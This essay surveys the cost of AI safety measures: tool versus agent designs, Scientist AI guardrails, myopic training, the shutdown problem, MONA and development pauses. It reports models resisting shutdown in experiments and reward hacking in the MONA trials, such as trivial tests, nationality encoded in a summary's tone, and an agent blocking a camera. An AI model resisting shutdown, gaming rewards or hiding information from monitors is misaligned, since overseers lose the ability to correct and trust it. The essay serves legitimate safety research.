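Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both start by calculating, from the existing data, which action would do best on some measure. A tool then explains the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run as a tool, that an AGI probably could too, and that people would have no reason to expect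 such a system to deceive them.

Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that most software acts without human approval. A computer reassigns its own memory, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. Programmers involve a person only when the person's advice is worth the trouble, which he thought was uncommon.

He also doubted that advice was as harmless as it sounds. An adviser that aims only to make predictions that come true might tell a sick man that he will certainly die soon, and his despair could make the prediction correct. If it aims for a good outcome instead, it might tell people falsehoods that lead them to do what it calculates is best. So a developer who removes the second step still has to decide what the first one should optimize.

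### What people lose by carrying out the advice themselves

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools, one of which is economic. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and investors who ask which stock to buy want the profit. An agent can provide these things directly, while a tool leaves part of the work to the user.

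A simple calculation shows how large this loss is. Suppose a finished task is worth $w$, and the time a person needs to carry out the advice costs $h$. If we ignore computing costs, an agent provides $w$. A tool provides $w - h$ if that is positive, and otherwise nothing, because nobody would bother. The loss is therefore

$$w - \max(w-h,\,0) = \min(w,\,h)$$

Suppose a software repair is worth $500. If a programmer spends half an hour applying and testing the suggested fix, at $80 an hour, the company loses $40 and still gets the other $460. Now suppose checking an old invoice saves 50 cents on average. If a clerk takes two minutes to act on the advice, at $30 an hour, that costs a dollar, so the company doesn't do it and loses the whole 50 cents. With a million such invoices, it loses $500,000.

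People using systems that do not pursue goals can get most of the value of agents when decisions are few and important, such as which drug to test next. They get little of it when the work consists of huge numbers of small tasks, or when an opportunity disappears before a person can act.

This cost is inherent because the safety measure forbids the system from acting. Better advice can reduce $h$, for example by including a finished patch instead of a description of one, but somebody still has to apply the patch. If that person accepts every patch without reviewing it, $h$ falls almost to zero, but the system is then effectively acting.

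The calculation leaves out the mistakes that people catch and the ones they make. In chess tournaments where people could consult programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later the players mainly chose among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. In such cases, using a tool instead of an agent improves results at first and worsens them later, even though it gives the same protection throughout.

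Developers are moving towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this is because users want agents and building them makes business sense. That is plausible, but demand for agents doesn't measure how much people would lose without them, since a customer would choose an agent over a tool of the same price even if it saved her only a minute.

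### Whether agents also become more intelligent

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system can choose which parts of a question to examine and how long to work on it. During training, it can choose which examples to study, and it can try out different designs for its own network. It can also run experiments. In each case, Gwern argues, a system that makes good choices will outperform one that uses whatever it is given.

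Choosing each test after seeing the earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a metal part fails. If she has to fix all her tests in advance, she needs about 1,000 parts, one for each degree. If she can wait for each result before choosing the next test, she can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range each time, which gives her the answer after ten tests because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. In general, finding the answer to within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the range takes about $1/\varepsilon$ tests when they are fixed in advance and about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ when each is chosen after the last result. Gwern cites a theoretical result of the same form for machine learning.

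For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, reached a professional level by learning to predict moves from human games. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those games.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and only answer questions. As with any protection, this shows only that the restriction can't improve performance, not how much it reduces it. The proof also assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent learns when not to act, and people want the protection because they doubt it will.

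Much of the argument doesn't count against non-agentic systems, because they can make many of the same choices. Google Maps would still be a tool if it used more computing power on difficult routes. The engineer doesn't need an agent to find the right temperature either. A tool can calculate that 500 degrees is the most informative test, and she can run it and report the result. Karnofsky made this point in 2012, saying that a tool could show what further data it needed and why. Ten tests would take her ten trips to the laboratory, so the loss is again her time.

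AlphaGo is a harder case. Nobody could have played all its practice games by hand, but the games took place inside a computer, so a rule against acting in the outside world would have allowed them. A stricter rule, against training any system to pursue a goal, would have forbidden them because AlphaGo was learning to win. It would also forbid rewarding reasoning models for correct final answers, as DeepSeek and others do. The stricter rule would therefore mean giving up useful capabilities today, but the loss may not be permanent, because nobody has shown that trial and error is the only way to learn such skills. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from training to predict a fixed collection of text.

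So Gwern's economic argument shows that there is an inherent cost. The argument about intelligence shows this only when a system needs more experiments than people can run, or when the protection also restricts training.

### Whether bounded services can replace open-ended agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people don't need a single powerful agent, because a large enough collection of AI services could do everything a general agent could. People value services such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and none of these requires every ability. People will keep wanting new services, but the collection can include AI systems that develop them. Drexler concludes that there is "no compelling, practical motivation" to build a self-modifying agent, which would be harder to develop and more dangerous.

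A company that wanted a better battery might use one service to search the literature, another to propose materials, a third to simulate them and a fourth to look for mistakes. Its managers would set the goal and the budget. They could test each service separately, replace the ones that failed, and have competing services check each other's work.

Drexler's proposal forbids less than Karnofsky's. Some of the services are agents, but each has a limited task and limited resources. A system that checked a million invoices and then stopped would be acceptable, so the company would not lose its $500,000. The proposal does rule out an open-ended agent that pursues a broad goal for as long as it runs.

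Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the proposal with Drexler and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

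Ngo doubted that complex work can be divided neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that task. People could require divisions they understand, but systems that learn their own internal organization usually perform better. Many services would also need the same abilities, so merging them would be efficient.

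Experience since then supports Ngo on this last point. Developers now sell general models that translate, write programs and analyse documents. But a model with broad knowledge can still perform a narrow task, as Drexler had argued. Anthropic's code scanner is an example.

Ngo's argument about coordination seems stronger. Someone or something has to choose the services, combine their results and see the plan through. A system that does this needs broad knowledge and has to work over long periods, so it begins to resemble the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. If people do it, they take time that a rival might save by automating the work. Ngo expected companies to remove the people eventually, because a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice contributes nothing. The whole system might then pursue a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

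The pressure to remove people from decisions should vary with the kind of decision. Drexler argues that competition gives companies little incentive to hand over strategic decisions to AI. By the calculation above, he is right about mergers, because a few hours of an executive's time cost almost nothing compared with the value of the decision. His argument is much less convincing for the thousands of small choices made every day to coordinate services, which together may determine what the company does.

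Drexler says there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that advanced services would make unsafe agents easier to build. He expects somebody to build them unless others actively prevent it.

### How Scientist AI would work

Most of Drexler's services could act, but in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) return to the idea of a system that only answers questions, and describe how to build one. They argue that an AI system is a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Their design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, greatly limits the system's influence and removes the goals.

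It has two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories that could explain them, each with a probability. An inference machine then uses all these theories to answer questions. If $D$ stands for the observations, $T$ for a theory, $X$ for a question and $Y$ for a possible answer, the standard rule for combining them is

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

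Suppose people in a village fall ill. The world model assigns 70 per cent probability to the theory that the well is contaminated and 30 per cent to the theory that spoiled food is the cause. Officials ask whether closing the well would end the illness. The chance is 90 per cent if the first theory is right. If the second is right, it is 10 per cent, because the outbreak might end anyway. The inference machine weights each chance by the probability of its theory and answers 66 per cent (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). An ordinary chatbot might have picked the likelier theory and told the officials to close the well.

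The system can use the same probabilities to calculate which test would be most useful. A sample of the well water would help decide between the theories, while another count of the patients probably wouldn't. Bengio and colleagues answer the claim that only agents can learn efficiently from experiments by having the system calculate what to test and people run the test.

The world model also treats what people write as evidence, not fact. If a newspaper reports that the well is clean, the theories have to explain why the reporter wrote that, and the reporter may have been mistaken or lying. Ordinary language models learn to imitate such statements, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues distrust these models.

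Several features are meant to keep goals out:

- Each question has only one correct probability, given the world model, so a fully trained system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next that could support a long-term plan.
- Its training doesn't reward it for anything that happens in the real world.
- It can make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or its answers affect nothing.

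The last feature deals with Yudkowsky's concern about self-fulfilling predictions. The system would estimate the sick man's chance of recovery in a world where he never hears the estimate, so frightening him could not make the answer more accurate.

All this describes an ideal, because no computer can consider every possible theory and a neural network has to approximate the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say the approximation improves with computing power and firm guarantees hold in the limit. We can infer little from those guarantees about how far a real system would be from the correct answer, or whether its errors would be harmless. Their paper is a research plan, so it can't show how well Scientist AI would compare with ordinary models as an adviser. Any shortfall would add to the cost, at least until better methods removed that shortfall.

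### Using a system without goals to check agents

Bengio and colleagues think developers may build agents anyway, so they propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks it if that probability is above a set limit. Since safety rules are often ambiguous, it also blocks an action that would probably break a rule under any plausible reading. In the short term, they would build the guardrail by further training an existing frontier model.

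The guardrail would preserve much of the value of agents, because they could still check invoices or repair software without a person carrying out each step. It has a different drawback, which is that it also blocks harmless actions. Suppose a bank's agent makes 1,000 payments, one of them fraudulent, and the guardrail blocks any payment with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being fraudulent. Without information about individual payments, it would give each a one in 1,000 chance and block them all. With better information, it might find that 990 are below the limit and block only the other ten, which would very probably include the fraudulent one. The number of honest payments blocked would fall from 999 to about nine.

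Better information and predictions reduce this cost, so it is only partly inherent. It remains high where nobody can yet tell safe actions from dangerous ones, because an honest guardrail would have to report that uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues also say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might get around it. Developers would therefore have to keep the non-agentic system as capable as the best agents. If the argument about intelligence is right and agents improve faster, the guardrail will become inadequate when people need it most.

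Putting a guardrail on an agent is weaker protection than having no agents. If the guardrail misses a dangerous action, the agent carries it out, whereas a person still decides whether to follow a tool's bad advice.

### How a simple loop turns advice into action

Anyone with a good adviser can easily turn it into an agent. A short program queries the system for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, adds the result to the next query, and repeats. The system itself doesn't need to change. In Karnofsky's terms, the program replaces the second step of a tool with that of an agent.

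Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could do this to Scientist AI, on purpose or by accident. The system might even suggest it. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool has to find the plan that makes the best use of its owner's resources, which include the tool itself. If the tool is smarter and faster than the owner's employees, the best plan may be to put it in charge.

The loop would have a goal even though the system inside it had none. If gaining computing power or avoiding a shutdown would make success more likely, an accurate system would include those steps in its answers. A person reading the answers could object to them, but the loop would carry them out. Still, such an agent might be safer than one trained by rewards, because its goal would be written down where people could inspect it, and they could ask the system for an honest forecast of what the loop would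 do.

Design alone therefore can't maintain the protection. Anyone who uses the loop gets back, at almost no expense, the $\min(w, h)$ that a tool gives up on each task. A company that refused to use it would be at a disadvantage for as long as its rivals were free to use it. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures are not enough, and call for laws, regulation and international treaties. Karnofsky had reached a similar conclusion about people who might release an agent to gain power. He thought they would ignore any theory of how to build safe agents, so security measures were needed to stop them.

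Enforcement would be easiest where the system runs on the developer's computers. The developer could tell a loop that asks 50 questions a minute from a person who asks 50 a day, and could limit how often anyone asks. A limit would stop fast loops but not slow ones, and it would inconvenience a laboratory with thousands of legitimate questions. The guardrail could also refuse questions that seem to be part of a dangerous plan, but a request for the next step in repairing a program gives few clues about whether a person or a script will carry it out. If the developer releases the model's parameters, it can't impose either restriction.

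A rule that only a person may carry out the advice would also be easy to satisfy but provide little protection. Gwern notes that drivers who follow a navigation app become part of the system, and together they can make traffic worse. The person may be unable to do more than obey. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose full reason for a move was a search through billions of possible continuations. People provide a real check only if they understand enough of the advice to reject it, and the time this takes increases $h$.

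The adviser's design still affects how much the rule has to do. If the adviser really has no goals, the authorities only have to stop people from building loops around it. If training has given it hidden goals, the authorities also have to worry about advice meant to mislead the people who follow it.

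## Whether short planning horizons must limit what a system can achieve

A milder protection lets AI systems act but trains them to ignore the distant future. Many of the plans people fear require a system to spend effort now to achieve more later, for example by gathering computing power or copying itself to another server. A system that gives later results no weight has no reason to start such a plan. It also has no reason to exploit its reward over many steps, for example by disabling a sensor and then collecting points that the sensor would have blocked.

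*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a subtler case, in which a system imitates a person carrying out a plan. If the system optimized for its future scores, it might give the person a simple plan to make them easier to imitate, an incentive that a myopic system lacks.

But much useful work is also investment. An engineer services a machine today so that it won't break down next month. Myopia limits a system less if developers can remove the harmful investments without losing the useful ones.

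### Why patient agents resist shutdown

The philosopher Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to build an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. One of his theorems concerns patience. It applies to any agent that meets five conditions, where "prefer" describes only how the agent chooses:

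- Its preference between two outcomes doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when the shutdown comes.
- Given any two outcomes, it either prefers one or rates them exactly equal.
- If it rates A at least as highly as B, and B at least as highly as C, it rates A at least as highly as C.
- It sometimes accepts less now for enough extra later, and sometimes turns down a gain now that would cost too much later.

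Thornley proves that such an agent will sometimes accept a worse result at an earlier step to prevent or cause a shutdown at a later one. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to do so.

His example is an agent that discovers facts. To be useful, it should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. Suppose it also rates a day without discoveries as equal to a day switched off. Then it rates finding 50 facts today and none tomorrow the same as finding 50 today and being shut down overnight, and it prefers finding none today and 101 tomorrow to either. So if it could prevent the shutdown by giving up today's research, it would.

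A discount factor shows how impatience changes this. If the factor is $\delta$, a result $t$ steps away counts for only $\delta^t$ of its full value. Suppose an agent can pay 1 now to prevent a shutdown that would cost it 10 in five steps. It pays if

$$10\,\delta^5 > 1$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, the future loss counts as 5.9, so the agent accepts an immediate loss to interfere with the button. At 0.5, the future loss counts as only 0.31, so the agent leaves the button alone. The agent's choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.63.

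The same calculation applies to the engineer's machine. If servicing it means a loss of 1 now but prevents a loss of 10 from a breakdown five steps later, the agent with a factor of 0.5 lets it break. Discounting depends on the size and timing of a loss, not its cause. When resisting shutdown and doing useful maintenance bring the same losses and gains at the same times, any discount that rules out one also rules out the other. The loss of useful maintenance is therefore inherent to this version of the protection.

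Moderate impatience doesn't guarantee safety either. Even with a discount factor of 0.5, the agent would give up 1 now to avoid any loss greater than 32 five steps later. Thornley thinks impatient agents are a promising idea, but says it depends on whether people can ensure that manipulating the button always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would make. A discount factor of zero removes the motive to manipulate the button, however large the later loss, but he expects that such an agent would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

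### Preferences with gaps

Thornley himself suggests dropping the third condition, so that an agent may have no preference between two outcomes without rating them equal. Someone torn between two very different jobs is often in this position. If she rated them exactly equal, adding $10 to one salary would settle the choice, but she remains torn.

He described this in 2024 as work in progress and later developed it under the name POST-agency, from "preferences only between same-length trajectories". The agent would still prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today if it would run until tomorrow night either way. But it would have no preference between a run that ends tonight and one that ends tomorrow, however many facts it found in each. Thornley's argument would then fail at the middle step, because the agent would no longer rate a day without discoveries as equal to a day switched off.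 The agent could be patient about its work without being willing to give anything up for more time.

An agent that meets the third condition can't come close to this. Suppose it might find zero to five facts in a run of either length, and always prefers more facts between two runs of the same length. It can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one.

The main objection is that this solution also greatly reduces performance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high safety tax on performance. Some of that loss could come from how the agent handles uncertainty about when it will be shut down. Suppose one plan yields 50 facts by noon and nothing afterwards, while another yields nothing by noon and 101 by evening. The first is better if people will probably switch the agent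 off at noon, and the second is better if they probably won't. The agent's preferences about runs of equal length don't determine which plan to choose, so it needs another rule. If that rule ignores how likely the shutdown is, the agent will sometimes spend the morning on work it will probably never finish.

Another drawback comes from Thornley's requirement that the agent never try to cause a shutdown. Thorstad omits this requirement from his version of the problem because people might want an agent to encourage them to switch it off if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

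Thorstad also questions whether such measures are necessary. An agent might have other goals, such as respect for what people want, that outweigh its reasons to keep running. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. A prompt telling them to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining to three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance.

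Clear instructions have almost no downside, so developers should try them first. But the models in these tests stood to lose little more than the chance to finish a list of problems if they were shut down. The results are weak evidence about how an agent with a long-term project would behave, and Thornley's theorem suggests that such an agent would have more reason to resist.

### How MONA supplies foresight

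In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) try to keep the benefit of a short horizon without losing useful plans. The agent is trained to optimize only one step ahead, and an overseer supplies the foresight.

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards the action $a_t$, in situation $s_t$, that gives the highest expected total of present and future rewards:

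$$r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's judgement:

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. Later rewards do not affect the training signal for an earlier action.

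Training the agent on an overseer's approval deals with the problem of the engineer's machine. An overseer who understands maintenance approves of the servicing, so the agent learns to do it. She doesn't approve of disabling the off switch, even if that would have the same drawbacks and benefits for the agent, whereas a discount factor would treat the two actions the same.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards when choosing an action. It still has an incentive to win approval for the present action, by misleading the overseer if necessary. The method also doesn't remove long-term aims a model acquired elsewhere, because it only stops this part of training from rewarding them.

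### Three experiments

In each experiment, the agents trained by the two methods received the same rewards. The only difference was whether later rewards affected the training of earlier actions.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, and the program's score depended on how many of them it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to get high scores by writing correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that always gave that answer. Its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model received lower scores in training but wrote programs that worked better.

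In the second experiment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, with a monitor penalizing any mention of it, and then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. With MONA, the model got roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and swapping made no difference.

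The third experiment used a simple grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 at every step. The game was supposed to end once the camera detected a block going in. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera's view with one of the blocks and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

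Whether MONA reduced performance depends on the measure. It scored lower on the training reward in all three experiments. But those rewards were faulty, and in the programming task, where the researchers could measure real performance independently, MONA did better. A perfect reward would have no flaws to exploit, so only MONA's disadvantage would remain.

These results also depend on the overseer being a reasonable judge. In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why MONA's model didn't write trivial tests too, since they were correct and should have scored just as well. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave higher scores to more thorough tests, although it was instructed to check only correctness. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Lindner considered the scoring model a fair stand-in for a person who can't judge the work perfectly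 but finds ten identical tests strange.

MONA also can't prevent cheating within one step. Models sometimes wrote good tests and then a program that only listed the expected answers. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs.

### Where the overseer can't see far enough

A MONA agent may find actions that its overseer would never have thought of, but it learns to take them only if she recognizes their value. This limits what it can achieve. Let $Q(a)$ be the true long-term value of an action and $\hat{Q}(a)$ the overseer's estimate, both including the immediate reward. If training works perfectly, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so the loss is

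$$\max_a Q(a) - Q(\hat{a}), \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_a \hat{Q}(a)$$

Suppose an agent developing a battery can test either a familiar compound or an unusual one. The overseer estimates their values at 60 and 40, but the true values are 60 and 90. The agent follows her estimates and tests the familiar compound, which is worth 30 less than the alternative. If she had valued the unusual one at 70, the agent would have lost nothing, because her estimates only need to rank the best action first. If her estimates are never wrong by more than $\eta$, the loss on each decision is at most $2\eta$, since she might overrate one action by that much and underrate the other by the same amount.

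The loss is zero when the overseer can see as far ahead as the system, and it grows as the system gets better at finding plans whose value she can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where the danger from hidden strategies is still limited.

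Filan wasn't sure that Move 37 was a good example, because Lee thought about it for a long time instead of dismissing it, and commentators soon began to see the point. Some openings that AI programs introduced look bad until someone plays them forward about ten moves, but that is a small part of a game that often lasts around 200. Lindner added that he often recognizes good research proposals that he would not have come up with himself. He thinks systems trained this way could become significantly superhuman, though perhaps not as capable as ordinary training could make them with a good reward. This seems plausible where people can check an idea much more easily than they can think of one, but less plausible for plans whose advantages would take years to appear.

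Developers can try to improve the overseer's foresight. The agent could explain its proposal first, which might persuade her to raise her estimate for the unusual compound, but it could also talk her into approving a bad plan. She could consult a prediction market, in which traders bet on the result. In the loan task, though, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

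Richard Ngo raised a related objection to myopic training in 2020. He argued that an agent can still learn long-term plans that mislead its overseers if they reward an action because they foresee a result that looks good to them. Filan concluded that the risk is greatest when overseers can see that a plan will succeed but not how. Lindner agreed that this could happen with a prediction market, but expected it to be uncommon when a person thinks through the plan herself.

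The overseer's foresight has to come from prediction, because approval based on real outcomes brings back the incentive that MONA was meant to remove. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone.

Training the agent over a horizon of several steps can also recover some performance. In the camera experiment, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates. The larger the errors, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do well, but longer horizons also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, there was a horizon at which the agent did well without cheating. However, the researchers had calculated the original estimates from an agent that already behaved as they wanted,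 so the experiment couldn't show how far an agent trained with MONA can surpass its overseer.

Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. For example, someone might assess an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of assessing the result after a day. As models become more capable, that step will probably have to get shorter, and the overseer will have to supply more of the foresight.

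### An experiment that would measure the gap

Filan proposed testing this with Go. Researchers would train a program with MONA, using approval from a weaker program that plays about as well as a 5-dan amateur, who is strong but far below professional level. They would then see how much better than its overseer the new program became.

To measure the capability lost by using MONA, researchers would also need to train an identical program in the ordinary way with the same computing power. Go has an exact reward, so neither program could cheat, and any difference in strength would be due to the overseer's limited foresight. They could repeat the test with stronger overseers, and with overseers that look ten moves ahead. If every MONA program ended up only slightly better than its overseer, the loss would be very large for systems far more capable than people. If even a weak overseer could train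 a program nearly as strong as the ordinary one, the loss might be small, at least in Go.

Lindner called the proposal a great experiment and thought other researchers could carry it out. He was more interested in realistic tasks, which were still the follow-up he most wanted in June 2025. His team had tried more complex settings early on, but the agents of the time were too weak to learn from them. Published replications of MONA are hard to find, although the team has released the code for the camera experiment.

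A realistic version could give two programming agents the same month-long project, one trained with MONA and the other in the ordinary way. Independent experts would judge the finished software using tests that neither agent had seen. This would measure MONA's net effect, counting both the good plans it missed and the cheating it prevented. To separate the two, the researchers would have to vary the overseer's skill while keeping the reward the same. Such a comparison would be much harder to run for plans that take years, where the overseer's foresight is likely to be worst.

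## Whether slowing down buys safety that nothing else can

An experiment on plans that take years to carry out will also take years, and developers may build far more capable systems before it ends. Slowing development would give researchers time to finish such experiments. It is also the clearest example of a safety measure whose drawback is inherent. If a rule delays a useful model by three months, no technique can let people use it during those months, because the delay is what provides the protection.

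### What the time is for

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers had so little to study. That year's models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or cheating, so he compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so he expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

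The 2023 essay *We're not ready* said that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the best models. It also said it was plausible that we should spend decades or more paused, or moving forward in small steps with pauses between them. But nobody could have studied a swarm of capable agents in 2023, because none existed.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect the work to take many years, and they propose delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best people at nearly all mental work.

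The disagreement is about how fast research reduces the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent today and falls by the same fraction each year. If it halves every year, it will be 5 per cent after two years. If it falls by only a tenth each year, it will still be about 16 per cent after two years and will take about 13 years to reach 5 per cent. Amodei's optimism fits a yearly reduction near one half and Lifland's view fits one nearer a tenth, although neither has given a figure and nobody knows how to measure the rate.

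Like delay, faster safety research can reduce the risk. If more money and computing power doubled its speed, researchers would need only half the time. But research rarely speeds up in proportion to its budget, and evidence about harms that build up slowly takes time to appear, however much is spent. Amodei also wants time for the public to decide how to use the technology, which a bigger research budget can't provide either.

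### What can go wrong when a slowdown ends

An old objection to pausing is that hardware keeps improving in the meantime. Suppose affordable computing power doubles each year, and a law freezes the size of training runs for three years. If the law then ends overnight, developers can start runs eight times as large, and nobody will have any experience with the models in between.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that this can happen only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if progress can then catch up to where it would have been. A law can make a sudden end less likely by raising the limit gradually. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof favours limits that officials can tighten or loosen, because nobody can say in advance when the most dangerous period will begin. A complete pause that came too early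 would waste time when research was least useful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) adds that people who found an early pause pointless might refuse a later one that they needed.

Another objection is that careful developers lose ground to careless ones. But the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. That seems right while American companies lead, though the effect would fade as Chinese companies caught up.

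### How much delay a rule causes

How long a pause lasts can differ from how long it postpones danger. Lifland estimated the delay using the AI Futures Model, which simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI systems together produce better AI. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day waiting period would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively.

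By contrast, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The company's other research continues during the delay, so the run can use better methods when it starts. The company mainly loses some weeks of help from the new model.

A waiting period slows the research itself, because every new model has to wait before it can help to build the next. A small equation shows why this matters more as progress speeds up. Let $A(t)$ be how useful the best model is for AI research at time $t$, and suppose this improves in proportion to the usefulness of the model that researchers may use, which is $L$ years old:

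$$A'(t) = k\,A(t-L)$$

Without a waiting period, $A$ grows exponentially at rate $k$. With one, it settles into growth at a lower rate $g$, where

$$g = k\,e^{-gL}$$

A wait of 73 days (0.2 years) would lengthen the doubling time of a model's usefulness from 8.3 months to 9.8 months, or from 51 days to 89 days if progress were faster. The same wait therefore slows fast progress proportionally more, which helps to explain why Lifland's estimates are larger for the later milestone, when AI systems do more of the research. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly should expect the rule to slow progress only a little, so they have less reason to oppose it, as the AI Futures Project observes about a similar proposal.

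The waiting period also has a commercial advantage, because a company can sell a new model while it waits to use it for research. Postponing a training run delays sales too. But the comparison is a little unfair, because Lifland assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, while the company postpones its training run only once. Amodei's version would probably cause less delay, because it would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities and companies could use smaller improvements immediately.

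The estimates are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of postponing a training run. The model's forecasts also change a lot between versions. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Estimates of a delay may vary less than estimates of a date, because many errors shift the forecasts with and without the rule equally.

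METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the AI Futures Model's conclusions were fairly robust to simplification. The simpler model's forecast depended most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how quickly AI takes over the research. This gives some reassurance about the complicated parts of the AI Futures Model, but a simpler version can contain the same mistakes as the original, and METR forecast dates but did not test waiting periods.

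### Caps on computing power for research

AI Futures would lengthen the waiting period, but it prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. In one version, a company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making its models more capable, and the company would still earn money from its existing models.

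Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. If a company secretly used the safety share to build better models, its rivals could then use the published work too. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. AI Futures therefore suggests starting the safety requirement at about 5 per cent and raising it if the arrangement works. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy data that other firms' AI systems had produced, since either would let them move research outside the cap.

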